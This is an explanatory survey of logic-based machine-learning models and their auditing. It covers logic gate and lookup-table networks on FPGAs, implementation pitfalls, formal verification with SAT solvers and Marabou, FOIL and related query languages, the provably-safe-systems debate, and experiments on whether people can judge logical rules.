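In *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) replaced neurons with logic gates. Each gate turns two bits into one, so there are 16 possible gates, including "and", "or" and "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one input is 1. Training can't change one gate into another gradually, so during training each position computes a weighted average of all 16 gates' outputs. The gates need versions that work on values between 0 and 1. For example, "x and y" becomes xy, and "exclusive or" becomes x + y − 2xy.

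After training, a program keeps the gate with the largest weight at each position. The last layer has a group of gates for each class, and the network predicts the class whose group outputs the most ones. The finished network can classify more than a million images of handwritten digits per second on one processor core.

*Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2024) arranges the gates in small trees that scan an image for local patterns. This raised accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, from 62% to 86%. *FPGN* (2026) argues that two-input gates make poor use of an FPGA's larger lookup tables.

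*ConvLUT* (Andronic, Weng and colleagues, 2026) builds networks directly from lookup tables. It trains a small network for each table, then fills the table in by running that network on every possible input, so the table reproduces the network exactly. Most tables have four two-bit inputs, which gives 256 entries.

The next table compares both designs on CIFAR-10 with FINN and fpgaconvnet, two systems that run more conventional networks on FPGAs.

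| Design | Accuracy | Time for one image | Chip resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| FINN | 80.1% | 283,000 ns | 46,253 lookup tables |
| fpgaconvnet | 86.0% | 410,000 ns | 47,000 lookup tables |
| Petersen and colleagues' gates | 80.2% | 24 ns | 16 million gates |
| ConvLUT, largest version | 80.1% | 32 ns | 2,130,538 lookup tables |

Petersen and colleagues give FINN's time as 45,600 ns. This matches its throughput of about 21,900 images per second, so it is the interval between results, not the time FINN takes to process one image. ConvLUT is about 8,800 times as fast as FINN, but it needs 46 times as many lookup tables, which is 84% of those on a very large chip.

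Counting the 1s in the network's output also takes up space. One network of 8,000 gates in *LILogic Net* (2025) needed 14,321 lookup tables, only 3,736 of them for the gates.

A circuit of 16 million gates describes the deployed model exactly and can run on almost any digital hardware, but it is far too large for a person to read.

### Inputs, rounding and missing values

A rule or formula usually leaves out the code that prepares its inputs. The jet formulas from 2023 need standardised measurements, which are calculated by subtracting each measurement's average in the training data and dividing by its standard deviation. The printed formulas don't include these averages and deviations, so anyone who entered raw measurements into a copied formula would get meaningless scores.

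Preparing the inputs can also be most of the work. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026) describes a heartbeat classifier built from 2,000 six-input lookup tables. A script translated the classifier into Verilog, a language for describing circuits, and each table in the model became one table on the chip. A separate circuit computes the 138 input bits from the heart's electrical signal.

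| Part | Lookup tables | Clock cycles | Energy per heartbeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input preparation | 17,064 | 3,540 | 8.25 microjoules |
| Classifier | 3,223 | 5 | 0.00046 microjoules |

Someone who copied only the classifier would still have to rebuild the preparation step, which is the larger part. That step uses statistics from the previous 500 heartbeats, so two devices with identical tables could classify the same beat differently if one had just been switched on. It also takes the position of each heartbeat's peak from the data set, whereas a real device would have to find the peaks itself. *Knowledge Distillation from Neural Networks to Differentiable Logic Networks* (2026) builds on logic networks that learn the thresholds for turning measurements into bits, so at least the thresholds are part of the model.

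Rounding can change a decision even when the inputs are identical. In Python, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.8, so the condition x + y ≥ 0.8 fails for x = 0.1 and y = 0.7, but it would hold in a database that stores exact decimals. Chips often use much coarser numbers. The 2024 jet formulas ran with 12-bit numbers that had 8 bits for the whole part, so neighbouring values were 1/16 apart. In that format, a constant such as 0.041 becomes either 0 or 0.0625.

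For logic networks, the equivalent step is converting trained values into bits. *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (2026) reports that an earlier conversion method substantially reduced the accuracy of deep networks.

The two versions of the loan rule can disagree when a value is missing. Suppose an applicant has a low income and owns a home, but the employment field is empty. The Python function returns an empty value, which Python treats as false, so a program that lists everyone it doesn't approve would include this applicant. In SQL the result is "unknown", and putting NOT in front of the rule also gives "unknown", so the applicant would appear in neither the list of approvals nor the list made with NOT.

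The condition "debt < 5000" is even riskier. If the debt is missing, Python stops with an error, but JavaScript treats the empty value as zero, so the applicant passes.

### Rule order and the meaning of "not"

A rule set also needs a method for choosing among rules that apply at the same time, and DMG's *PMML 4.1* offers three. Suppose four rules apply to an applicant, in this order: refer to a manager (weight 0.4), refuse (0.7), approve (0.5) and approve (0.4).

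| Method | How it chooses | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| firstHit | First rule that applies | Refer |
| weightedMax | Rule with the largest weight | Refuse |
| weightedSum | Class with the largest total weight | Approve (0.9) |

Ties also need a convention. In PMML, if two classes have the same total, the model predicts the one listed first in the file's data dictionary, so reordering that list could change decisions.

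The word "not" causes a subtler problem. Take a program with three statements:

- Ana and Ben are applicants.
- Ben has defaulted on a loan.
- For all x, if x is an applicant and x has not defaulted, approve x.

In classical logic, you can conclude "Ana has not defaulted" only if it follows from the statements, and it doesn't. Many rule engines, including Prolog, instead use negation as failure, meaning they treat anything they cannot prove as false.

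| Question | Classical logic | Negation as failure |
|---|---|---|
| Has Ana defaulted? | Unknown | No |
| Should the bank approve Ana? | Unknown | Yes |
| Should the bank approve Ben? | Unknown | No |

Ben's case is unknown in classical logic because the rule gives one reason for approval and doesn't exclude others. Negation as failure works well if the bank has a complete record of defaults. If the record leaves out foreign loans, the program will approve people who defaulted abroad.

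Even engines that use negation as failure can behave differently on the same rules. Given the rules "approve Ana if she is not referred" and "refer Ana if she is not approved", standard Prolog loops forever without returning an answer. An answer-set solver, another kind of rule engine, finds two solutions, one in which Ana is approved and one in which she is referred.

### Inference engines and programs that never stop

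A program can run a propositional rule by checking its conditions once. For a first-order rule such as the guarantor policy, the program has to search for values of y that satisfy its conditions. Rules that build on each other need an inference engine to chain them.

With full first-order logic, this process may never end. If Ana is a person, every person has a mother, and every mother is a person, then Ana has a mother, who has a mother, and so on. A program that lists all the consequences would run forever. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide in every case whether a first-order conclusion follows from given statements. A systematic search will eventually find a proof if there is one, but may continue forever if there isn't.

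A Datalog program always finishes because its rules cannot create new objects, so the number of possible facts is finite. With 1,000 customers, for example, a relation between two customers can hold for at most a million pairs. The engine applies the rules in rounds and stops when a round adds no new facts. If rules can do unrestricted arithmetic, the program may never finish, because a rule such as "if n is on the list, so is n + 1" can keep producing new numbers.

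The same rules can behave differently in different engines. For example, one rule for "ancestor" is that x is an ancestor of y if x is an ancestor of one of y's parents. Standard Prolog can loop forever on this rule because its first step in applying the rule is to apply the same rule again. A Datalog engine can evaluate it without looping forever.

### Establishing that two implementations are the same model

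An auditor comparing two implementations should start from raw inputs, such as the heart signal or the bank's records, because a test on prepared inputs can't reveal differences in preparation. The auditor also needs to know each version's number format and how it handles missing values, chooses between rules and evaluates "not".

If the model has 20 yes-or-no inputs, a program can compare the two versions on all 1,048,576 combinations. For larger models, the auditor has to rely on a sample or a proof. If 10,000 random cases produce no disagreement, the auditor can be 95% confident that the versions disagree on less than about 0.03% of similar cases. Random cases rarely include an empty field or a total exactly at a threshold, so the auditor should add these.

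PMML files can include sample inputs with their expected outputs, so that the receiving system can check its own results against them. Andronic and colleagues similarly check their Verilog code by simulating it on the same test cases as the trained model.

The auditor should compare decisions as well as scores. A difference of 10⁻⁸ would fall within the limit used in the ONNX study, but it could still turn an approval into a refusal for an applicant whose score is right at the threshold.

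## Checking a model by machine once it is written in logic

If a model is a logical formula, a program can often settle a question about it for every input at once, once the auditor has written the question as a formula too. Test cases can't rule out a fault that none of them triggers.

### Audit questions as formulas

Many audit questions have this form:

for all x: if P(x), then Q(M(x))

Here x is an input, M(x) is the model's output for x, P is a property of inputs and Q is a property of outputs. For example, to check whether the loan model refuses everyone who has neither a high income (a) nor long employment (c), an auditor would set P to "not a and not c" and Q to "refuse".

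To check such a statement, a program searches for a counterexample, meaning an input with property P whose output lacks property Q. A counterexample here would have to satisfy "not a", "not c" and the approval rule "a, or both b and c". If a is false, the rule requires c, which contradicts "not c". No counterexample exists, so the statement holds for every applicant. SAT solvers do this kind of reasoning on propositional formulas, sometimes with millions of variables.

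Whether home ownership (b) can change a decision by itself is a question about two applicants:

there exist x and y such that x and y have the same a and c, b is 0 in x and 1 in y, and M(x) ≠ M(y)

The approval rule is "a" when b = 0 and "a or c" when b = 1. The two differ only if a is false and c is true, so the witness is an applicant without a high income but with long employment. The model rejects this applicant without a home, because 2a + b + c is 1, and approves the same applicant with a home, because the sum is 2. Anyone can confirm this without trusting the solver by running the model on both cases.

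### The cost of checking a rule against a network

The loan rule has three inputs, so any checking method would work. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) studies how hard it is in general to check whether a rule holds for a trained network. The rules can use ranges for single inputs, comparisons of weighted sums, or M-of-N conditions. They can also be monotonicity rules, such as the bank's promise that buying a home never causes a refusal. A monotonicity rule compares two inputs, so Wurm treats two copies of the network, run side by side, as one larger network.

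Checking any of these rules is co-NP-complete for ReLU networks, and for networks with step functions, yes-or-no inputs, and weights of −1, 0 or 1.

"Co-NP" means that a false rule always has a short disproof that a program can check quickly. For a ReLU network, the disproof lists which units are at zero. This reduces the network to a plain weighted sum, for which a standard method can quickly find an input that breaks the rule. "Complete" means that the problem is as hard as any in its class. Wurm shows this by turning any propositional formula into a network whose output reaches 1 only if some assignment makes the formula true. A fast way to check the rule "the output is always below 1" would therefore solve every SAT problem fast, which no known method does.

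In the worst case, the time to check a rule can double with each added unit, but many checks take only seconds because solvers can rule out large groups of cases together. A check can end in a proof, a counterexample or a timeout, and a timeout is not evidence that the rule is true.

Wurm also proves a limit on how fully rules can determine a network's numerical outputs, such as credit scores. Leaving monotonicity rules aside, a finite set of rules can determine a ReLU network's output for every input only if that output is the same for every input. Otherwise, there is some small box of inputs in which the output varies but each rule's condition is either true throughout or false throughout. Adding layers that shift inputs slightly within this box would change the function the network computes. The new network would still satisfy every rule, because inside the box it only produces outputs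 that the old one already gave there. Rules can still determine yes-or-no decisions completely, as they do for the loan model.

### Prophecy

Wurm knew of no earlier attempt to verify extracted rules, but a team that included Divya Gopinath and Corina Păsăreanu had published one in 2019. Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman (2025), in *Prophecy*, describe the tool that grew out of it. It works in four steps:

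1. It runs the network on training data and records the neurons in one layer, usually close to the output.
2. A decision-tree learner looks for patterns in these neurons that predict the output, such as "neuron 2 is on and neuron 0 is off, therefore class 1".
3. The tool keeps the patterns that have no exceptions in the training data, and measures how well they hold on new data.
4. It passes the most common pattern for a class to Marabou, a neural-network verifier, which searches for an input that fits the pattern but gets a different output.

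The first three steps resemble the extraction methods described earlier. The fourth can turn a statistical pattern into a proved one, but the proof doesn't cover every possible input. Prophecy takes the training inputs that fit the pattern and records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and each neuron in the layer. Marabou looks for counterexamples only within these ranges. If it finds one or runs out of time, Prophecy narrows the search by fixing the neurons to their values for a single training input, and finally by fixing the input as well. The last search always yields a proof, but it proves no more than running the network once on that input would. An auditor who reads that a rule is "proved" therefore needs to know which of these searches produced the proof.

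Gopinath and colleagues demonstrate the tool on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds, over the full ranges. The rule uses the last layer, whose ten neurons are evidently the scores for the ten digits. It requires the score for 5 to be above 2,202.6 and sets an upper limit on each of the other nine scores. Eight of those limits are below 2,202.6, so the rule itself guarantees that 5 scores higher than those eight digits, and only the comparison with 9 needed further proof.

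A rule for the digit 2 was a more serious test, because it used the on-off pattern of an earlier layer with 32 neurons. Marabou proved that images in the ranges could not be classified as any digit from 4 to 9, but it timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

The tool also extracts rules from CLIP, a large model that matches images with captions, but Gopinath and colleagues report only statistics for CLIP. They looked for patterns that show when CLIP classifies a picture of a car or truck correctly. Their best rule had no exceptions in the training data but was right only 67% of the time on new pictures. With 263,168 neuron values per picture and fewer than 500 pictures, a tree learner can easily find patterns that fit by chance.

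### FOIL and minimal reasons

A verifier can only check questions written in a precise format, so some researchers have designed languages for writing questions about models. *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability* (Arenas, Baez and colleagues, 2021) introduces FOIL, short for first-order interpretability logic. In the paper's example, a bank's model uses seven yes-or-no facts, and the user asks whether it could ever approve a married person without children. The user states only the question, and a program works out how to answer it.

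FOIL's variables stand for full or partial descriptions of an input. In the loan model, (0, ⊥, 1) describes someone with no high income and long employment, and the symbol ⊥ leaves home ownership open. FOIL has two basic predicates:

- Pos(x) means that x is a full description and the model approves it.
- x ⊆ y means that y agrees with x on every fact that x fills in.

The formula "there exists x such that Pos(x) and (0, ⊥, ⊥) ⊆ x" means that someone without a high income can get a loan. This is true because the model approves (0, 1, 1). So FOIL is first-order, with several variables and relations between them, even though the models it describes are propositional. It can also express the question about home ownership. Arenas and colleagues call a decision biased if changing only protected facts, such as age or gender, would reverse it.

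FOIL can also define the reasons for a decision. A partial description is a sufficient reason if it matches the applicant and every way of filling its gaps leads to the same decision. It is minimal if removing any fact would allow a different decision.

| Applicant (a, b, c) | Decision | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 0) | refuse | no high income and no long employment |
| (0, 0, 0) | refuse | no high income and no home; no high income and no long employment |
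| (1, 1, 1) | approve | high income; a home and long employment |

The refused homeowner in the first row learns that home ownership made no difference, because the two listed facts lead to refusal either way. This reason has no exceptions, unlike a formula fitted to the model's behaviour near one applicant. But one decision can have thousands of minimal reasons, as a TELL neuron can have thousands of minimal input sets.

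A user might prefer the shortest reason, which for (1, 1, 1) is "high income". Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026) prove in *ExplAIner* that no FOIL formula can define the shortest reason, even for decision trees. This is because any given formula can't distinguish a reason with n facts from one with n + 1 once n is large enough.

Their new language, also called ExplAIner, adds a predicate that compares how many facts two descriptions fill in. It extends the approach of *A Uniform Language to Explain Decision Trees* (2023) to other models with yes-or-no inputs. A program can answer any given ExplAIner question with a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, regardless of the model's size, although each call may be slow. This only works for models where a program can quickly tell whether a partial description guarantees an approval or a refusal, which is true of decision trees but not of neural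 networks in general.

### Easy and hard questions

How hard a question is to answer depends on both the question and the kind of model. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares three kinds of model with yes-or-no inputs. In the table, "quick" means the time needed to answer grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. The decision diagrams, which include decision trees, test each input at most once on any path.

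| Question | Decision diagram | Single neuron | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k facts reverse the decision? | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | quick | quick | co-NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | quick | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| How many ways of filling the gaps lead to approval? | quick | #P-complete | #P-complete |

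A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof, and in co-NP if every "no" answer does. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, because even checking a proposed reason can require a difficult search. #P is the counting version of NP.

ReLU networks do worst or tie for worst on every question, while single neurons and decision trees each have an advantage over the other. To find the shortest reason for a single neuron's decision, a program can add facts in order of how strongly they support the decision, until the remaining facts couldn't reverse it. A decision tree has no such ordering, so the program may have to try many combinations. But counting the inputs a tree approves is easy, because each path to an approval covers a known number of them. Barceló and colleagues don't claim that their measure captures what people find easy to understand.

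Some questions are hard to answer even about a decision tree. Arenas and colleagues call a decision stable if changing any single fact would leave it the same. In the loan model, the only stable approval is for the applicant with all three advantages. Determining whether a partial description of an input to a decision tree can be completed to give a stable approval is NP-hard. By contrast, FOIL questions that use only "there exists" or only "for all" can be answered quickly for trees.

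Arenas and colleagues tested 60 random questions of these quick kinds on trees with up to 1,000 leaves and 350 inputs, and none took more than 2.5 seconds on a modest computer. Their program also handles numerical inputs by dividing them into ranges and treating each range as a yes-or-no fact. For example, if a tree tests whether age is at most 16 and whether it is at most 24, and the question involves an age of 18, the program divides ages into four ranges.

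### Querying a network's weights

FOIL uses only a model's inputs and outputs. *Query languages for neural networks* (2024) compares this approach with querying the network itself, stored as a graph of neurons with weights. The second approach uses first-order logic with sums, a language that resembles SQL.

*Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) gives examples of logical formulas that can be used to check a model. One finds the connections that could be removed without changing the output for a given input. Another determines whether changing one input can move the output by more than a chosen amount, such as whether changing home ownership can move a score by that much. The second formula requires a limit on the number of layers and a fixed number of inputs.

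With the same restrictions, the language can express every question about the network's outputs that uses only linear arithmetic, and a program can answer each of them quickly. Without a limit on layers, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network ever gives a nonzero output, even if it has only one input. The restrictions help because a ReLU network divides its inputs into regions and computes a weighted sum in each, so a program can go through the regions one by one. But the number of regions can grow very fast with the number of inputs and layers, so the result is more useful for a network with three inputs than for one that processes photographs.

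If the number of layers has no limit, the language can only express trivial questions about a network's outputs, meaning those with the same answer for every network. A formula can only relate neurons that are a limited number of connections apart, and inserting long chains of neurons can stretch a network without changing its result. Grohe also describes a version with recursion, which can evaluate networks of any depth.

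### Auditing a hidden decision tree

An auditor can test whether a decision tree relies on home ownership by comparing pairs of leaves with opposite decisions. If the conditions for two such leaves conflict only on home ownership, changing that fact can reverse a decision. A tree with 1,000 leaves has at most 499,500 pairs to compare, which a computer can do quickly.

But companies may refuse to hand over their models. *XAudit* (Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri, 2022) studies auditors who can only submit inputs and read the answers, and examines how much it helps if the company also explains each answer. For a decision tree, the natural explanation is the path of tests that led to the decision.

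The auditor starts with any input and reads its path through the tree. If the path doesn't test the feature the auditor is looking for, the auditor changes one value that it does test, to send the next input down a different branch. The search ends when the feature appears or no branches are left. In the worst case, the number of queries is proportional to the number of nodes in the tree.

Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of inputs that differ only in the feature. If the feature changes the decision for 1% of pairs, the auditor needs about 300 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. At 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000. For trees with yes-or-no inputs, a known algorithm can reconstruct the whole tree from the tree's outputs alone, but the algorithm's running time grows with a power of 2^depth, which is 32,768 for a tree of depth 15.

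Yadav and colleagues ran their auditor 1,000 times on each of several trees. The table shows the average number of queries for trees of depth 15.

| Data set and feature | Nodes in tree | Queries with paths | Queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, gender | 1,158 | 10 | 160 |
| Forest cover, wilderness area | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default, sex | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

All these trees used the feature, so both methods could stop as soon as they found it. If a tree doesn't use the feature, an auditor with paths has to explore the whole tree but can then be certain that the feature is unused, while random testing can only show that it rarely matters.

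Yadav and colleagues treat a feature as sensitive if it appears on a path. This criterion is slightly too broad, because a tree can test a feature and reach the same decision whatever the result. Before accusing the company, an auditor should look for two inputs that differ only in that feature and receive different decisions.

Some explanations are even more informative. Suppose the model is a single neuron with numerical inputs, and the company explains a decision by returning the nearest input that gets the opposite decision. The difference between the two inputs is proportional to the neuron's weights, so one query shows whether a given weight is zero. With the loan model's weights, the three input values would change in the ratio 2:1:1.

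All these results assume that the company answers truthfully. If it uses a model other than the one being audited to answer every query, the auditor can't detect this, so Yadav and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the model and answer instead.

### Verifiers that work on the weights directly

A verifier such as Marabou works directly on a network's weights, so extracting rules first may be unnecessary. The formula it checks has one case split per ReLU and describes the network exactly.

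An annual competition compares tools for verifying neural networks. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams took part, with 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers supplied the networks as ONNX files and used a standard format for the questions about them. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the next edition in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. It again compared how fast the verifiers are and how well they scale.

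The competition's networks have ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 300 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights each, to the image network VGG16, with about 138 million weights. But the number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. The questions about VGG16 concerned slight changes to a given photograph, in some cases to only a few pixels. Few units can switch between zero and a positive value under such small changes, so the verifier has few cases to consider. Prophecy's digit network was far smaller, yet Marabou timed out on it in 2025, probably because the ranges covered 917 different training images and left many more units able to switch.

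Extraction can help a verifier by supplying candidate properties to prove. A verifier needs P and Q as formulas, and nobody can write "the photograph contains a pedestrian" as a formula about pixels. This is one reason so many benchmark questions concern small changes to a given input. Prophecy's patterns instead give conditions on internal neurons, and these conditions may correspond to something more meaningful than a range of pixel values.

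Patterns can also split a long proof in two. To prove that every input with property A leads to an output with property B, Gopinath and colleagues first look for a middle-layer pattern that guarantees B. The verifier then only has to prove that A always produces this pattern, which involves just the layers up to that point. It can reuse the proof that the pattern guarantees B for other questions about B.

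Extraction also helps because many questions are much easier to answer about a decision tree than about a network. However, if the tree only approximates the network, a proof about the tree may not hold for the network. Proving that the two always agree would solve this, but it requires checking the tree's rules against the network, which is co-NP-complete. If the tree is accurate enough, it is simpler to use it in place of the network, so that the proof applies to the model making the decisions.

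### Turning learned networks into verified code

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose this kind of replacement on a much larger scale:

1. Developers train a neural network to perform a task.
2. AI tools extract what the network has learned and rewrite it as an ordinary program.
3. An AI system writes a proof that the program meets a formal specification.
4. A small, trusted program checks the proof, and computers refuse to run code that lacks a valid one.

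The proposal is attractive mainly because nobody has to trust the AI that wrote the program or the proof. Checking each step of a finished proof is routine, even though finding one can be very hard. The network's weights don't matter either, since the network no longer makes the decisions.

MIPS, the program extractor that Tegmark helped develop, performs a version of the second step, but so far only on tiny networks. A program extracted from a large language model would be extremely long, but length matters less for machine checking than for a human reader, because a machine can check a long proof.

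Writing the specification may be a bigger obstacle. "Buying a home never causes a refusal" takes one line of logic, but "Never help anyone build a weapon" would need exact definitions of helping and of weapons. A proof would be reliable only to the extent that those definitions were right.

Andrew Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world. To prove that a machine will never hurt anyone, you need a mathematical model of the machine's surroundings and of human bodies. If that model is wrong or incomplete, someone can still get hurt even if the proof is flawless. Dickson doubts that anyone can build sufficiently accurate models for the most serious threats from AI, or measure the starting conditions precisely enough to apply them. Someone would also have to inspect the hardware to make sure it runs the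 verified program.

One reply is that many audit questions are only about the program. For example, an auditor can use the approval rule to prove whether home ownership can change a loan decision, without a theory of the housing market. The proof assumes that the bank's records are correct and that no clerk overrides the program, but people can check both separately.

Another reply is that engineers already rely on imperfect models when they calculate whether a bridge will stand. They add safety margins and inspect the bridge afterwards. A proof makes inspection easier because its assumptions must be explicit, so inspectors know what to monitor. The comparison is weaker for AI systems that interact with people, since nobody has equations for human behaviour as reliable as those for steel.

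These replies make a stronger case for proving limited claims than for guaranteeing safety. For example, a proof could establish that a DNA synthesizer's control program rejects every sequence on a list of known dangerous ones, but not that the list is complete or that nobody will find a way to run the machine without the program.

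## Experiments on whether people can audit by reading rules

If nobody can write down exactly what a model should do, a solver can't check it, and a person has to read its rules and judge them. Researchers often assume that people can do this, but few have run experiments to find out.

Those experiments measure different skills. A person might study the loan rule "approve if a, or both b and c" to learn how the bank decides, use it to predict the decision for one applicant, or search it for a fault, such as refusing a kind of applicant the bank never meant to refuse. Predicting a decision only requires following the rule for a given applicant, while finding a fault also requires thinking of an applicant for whom the rule goes wrong.

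### Judging rules in capture the flag

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, gave 62 adults a task much like an audit. Each participant saw a grid with a blue team, a flag and sometimes red players, who never moved. Blue won by bringing the flag home while avoiding the red players. The participant also saw a set of rules for blue's movements and had to decide whether they guaranteed a win.

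The rules were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time to ordinary logic. "Always from step 0 to step 10, x < 4" means that blue stays to the left of column 4 for all of those steps. "Eventually from step 0 to step 10, x = 4" means that blue is in column 4 at least once. Participants chose among three answers:

- The rules are valid, so every plan that obeys them wins.
- The rules are invalid because no plan can obey them.
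- The rules are invalid because some plan that obeys them loses.

Apart from the case where no plan can obey the rules, the participant had to judge this statement:

for all plans p: if p obeys the rules, then p wins

It has the same form as the audit questions that solvers answer. Suppose the rules require only that blue reach the flag by step 15 and be home by step 30, and a red player stands between blue and the flag. A reader who pictures a sensible player will imagine blue walking around the red player and winning. But the rules also allow blue to walk into the red player, so they don't guarantee a win.

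Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three answers would have scored 33%, but approving everything without reading it would have scored about 50%, because half of the rule sets were valid.

Most of the errors were dangerous ones, in which participants accepted rules that allowed blue to lose. Participants were wrong about such rules more often than they were right, but the reverse was true for valid rules. Siu and colleagues suggest that people stopped checking once they found one winning plan.

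The thirteen participants who were familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics, did only slightly better. Familiarity correlated weakly with the score (0.28). These experts were very confident, and about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, so a company would have learned little from their confidence about whether the rules were safe.

Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between rules shown as formulas, as indented English text and as decision trees. Many preferred the English version, but it didn't make them significantly more accurate, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. Longer rule sets weren't significantly harder either, but all the rule sets were short, with between 17 and 49 symbols.

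Siu and colleagues also searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that describe temporal logic as interpretable, and found 25 that claim people can interpret it. Three cited relevant research from the social sciences. None had tested the claim on anyone other than the paper's own authors.

Earlier experiments used only people with some training in logic. In one that Siu and colleagues review, students in a verification class interpreted 89% of the symbols in a formal language correctly, but only 63% of the incomplete operations. In another, people judged whether a single sequence of events satisfied a formula. They did better than the capture-the-flag players but, like them, had more trouble when the correct answer was no than when it was yes.

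Most of the participants were new to both the logic and the game, and they had no tools. Temporal rules are also harder to judge than the loan rule, because a reader has to consider every path a player might take. The result is strong evidence that precision alone doesn't make logic readable, but weaker evidence about trained auditors who read short rules about single decisions.

### Drawing examples before answering

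Having people work through examples might help. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried this with 55 adults and a similar game, in which blue has 30 steps to reach a goal without coming within one square of a red player. This time the only possible answers were valid and invalid, so random guessing would score 50%.

One group just read the rules. In the other two groups, participants had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before they could answer "valid", or one losing path that obeyed them before they could answer "invalid". For one of these groups, a program checked each path and rejected any that broke the rules.

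| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Read the rules | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drew paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drew paths that a program checked | 67% | 40 minutes |

All three groups did better than chance, but the differences between them weren't significant. After Hurley and colleagues excluded eight people who had given up, each group had only 13 to 15 members, and chance alone can easily produce a five-point difference between groups that small. The experiment therefore rules out a large benefit from drawing paths, but not a small one.

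The paths people drew help to explain their errors. When no program checked the paths, 34% of them broke the rules they were supposed to illustrate, so some people had misread the rules. But when the rules were faulty, people who gave the wrong answer were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules, which suggests that people could follow the rules and still miss the losing path.

One participant found a better approach, which was to imagine a robot trying to get caught. If even that robot couldn't get caught while obeying the rules, the participant only had to check that it would reach the goal in time.

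Unlike in the first experiment, people were not significantly worse at judging faulty rules than valid ones. The tendency to approve may therefore depend on the task's design.

A solver could have answered every question in both experiments, since "blue wins" is easy to write as a formula. Hurley and colleagues used winning as a stand-in for goals that are harder to define, such as "watch out for nearby cyclists". They argue that people who can't check rules against a simple, clearly stated goal will probably do worse with a vague one.

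### When learned programs helped students

Results are better in experiments where people apply a correct rule. In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues tried to meet a standard that the computer scientist Donald Michie proposed in 1988. It requires a learning system to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study only the data.

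The researchers tested 43 students with a good background in logic and Prolog programming. The students had to work out when invented chemicals would react. The hidden concept was "grandparent", with parents and children disguised as chemicals, so it linked two objects through a third. An inductive logic programming system learned the concept from examples and expressed it as four first-order rules.

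One group of 22 students first tried to work out the concept from the same examples. Only one succeeded, and the researchers left that student out of the scores. The others then answered seven questions about new cases, read the learned rules and answered seven similar questions. The second group did an unrelated task and then read the rules.

| Students | Average score out of 7 |
|---|---|
| After studying examples | 1.76 |
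| Same students after reading the rules | 5.24 |
| Second group after reading the rules | 4.33 |

The second group matters because the first might have improved through practice alone. The second group's score of 4.33 is far above the first group's 1.76 before seeing the rules, and not significantly below its 5.24 afterward. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because guessing on the five yes-or-no questions, out of seven in total, would average 2.5, and many students in the first group had probably answered "don't know" before they saw the rules.

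This is good evidence that people with some training can learn a relational concept from rules when they can't work it out from examples. But the rules were correct, and the researchers never asked participants whether the rules contained errors.

Muggleton and colleagues came closer to answering that question in another experiment, with 78 students. The students read four programs about family relations, each with a meaningless name such as "p". They had to answer seven questions about each program and say what it meant.

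| Program | Students who named it correctly | Score with correct name | Score with wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

Students who recognised the concept scored higher. But the 46 who gave the wrong name for "grandfather" still got about five of the seven questions right, so people can often apply a rule without recognising what it describes. An auditor needs to do both, because someone could apply a bank's rule correctly to each applicant and never notice that it refuses nearly all single parents.

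"Ancestor" was the hardest program, even though it was much shorter than "great-grandparent". The "ancestor" program refers to itself, so a reader may have to apply it several times to answer one question.

### The cognitive window

Rules can also make people perform worse. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, taught people a game that is noughts and crosses in disguise. Players take turns claiming nine territories on three islands, and win by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. The learned rules depend on how many moves away the win is:

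- To win in one move, complete a line.
- To win in two, make a move that gives you two pairs and leaves your opponent with none. A pair is two of your marks in a line whose third place is empty. Your opponent can block only one of them.
- To win in three, make a move that gives you one pair, so that your opponent has to block it, and that lets you reach a position with two pairs on your next turn.

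All participants practised on example positions and found out which moves were correct. Half also received explanations in words and pictures based on the rules. The main analysis covered the 58 of 90 online participants whose scores before training were close to average.

The explanations helped with wins in two moves (p = 0.028) and had no observable effect on wins in one. For wins in three moves, the performance of people who received explanations fell (p = 0.005). Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because many adults already knew how to play.

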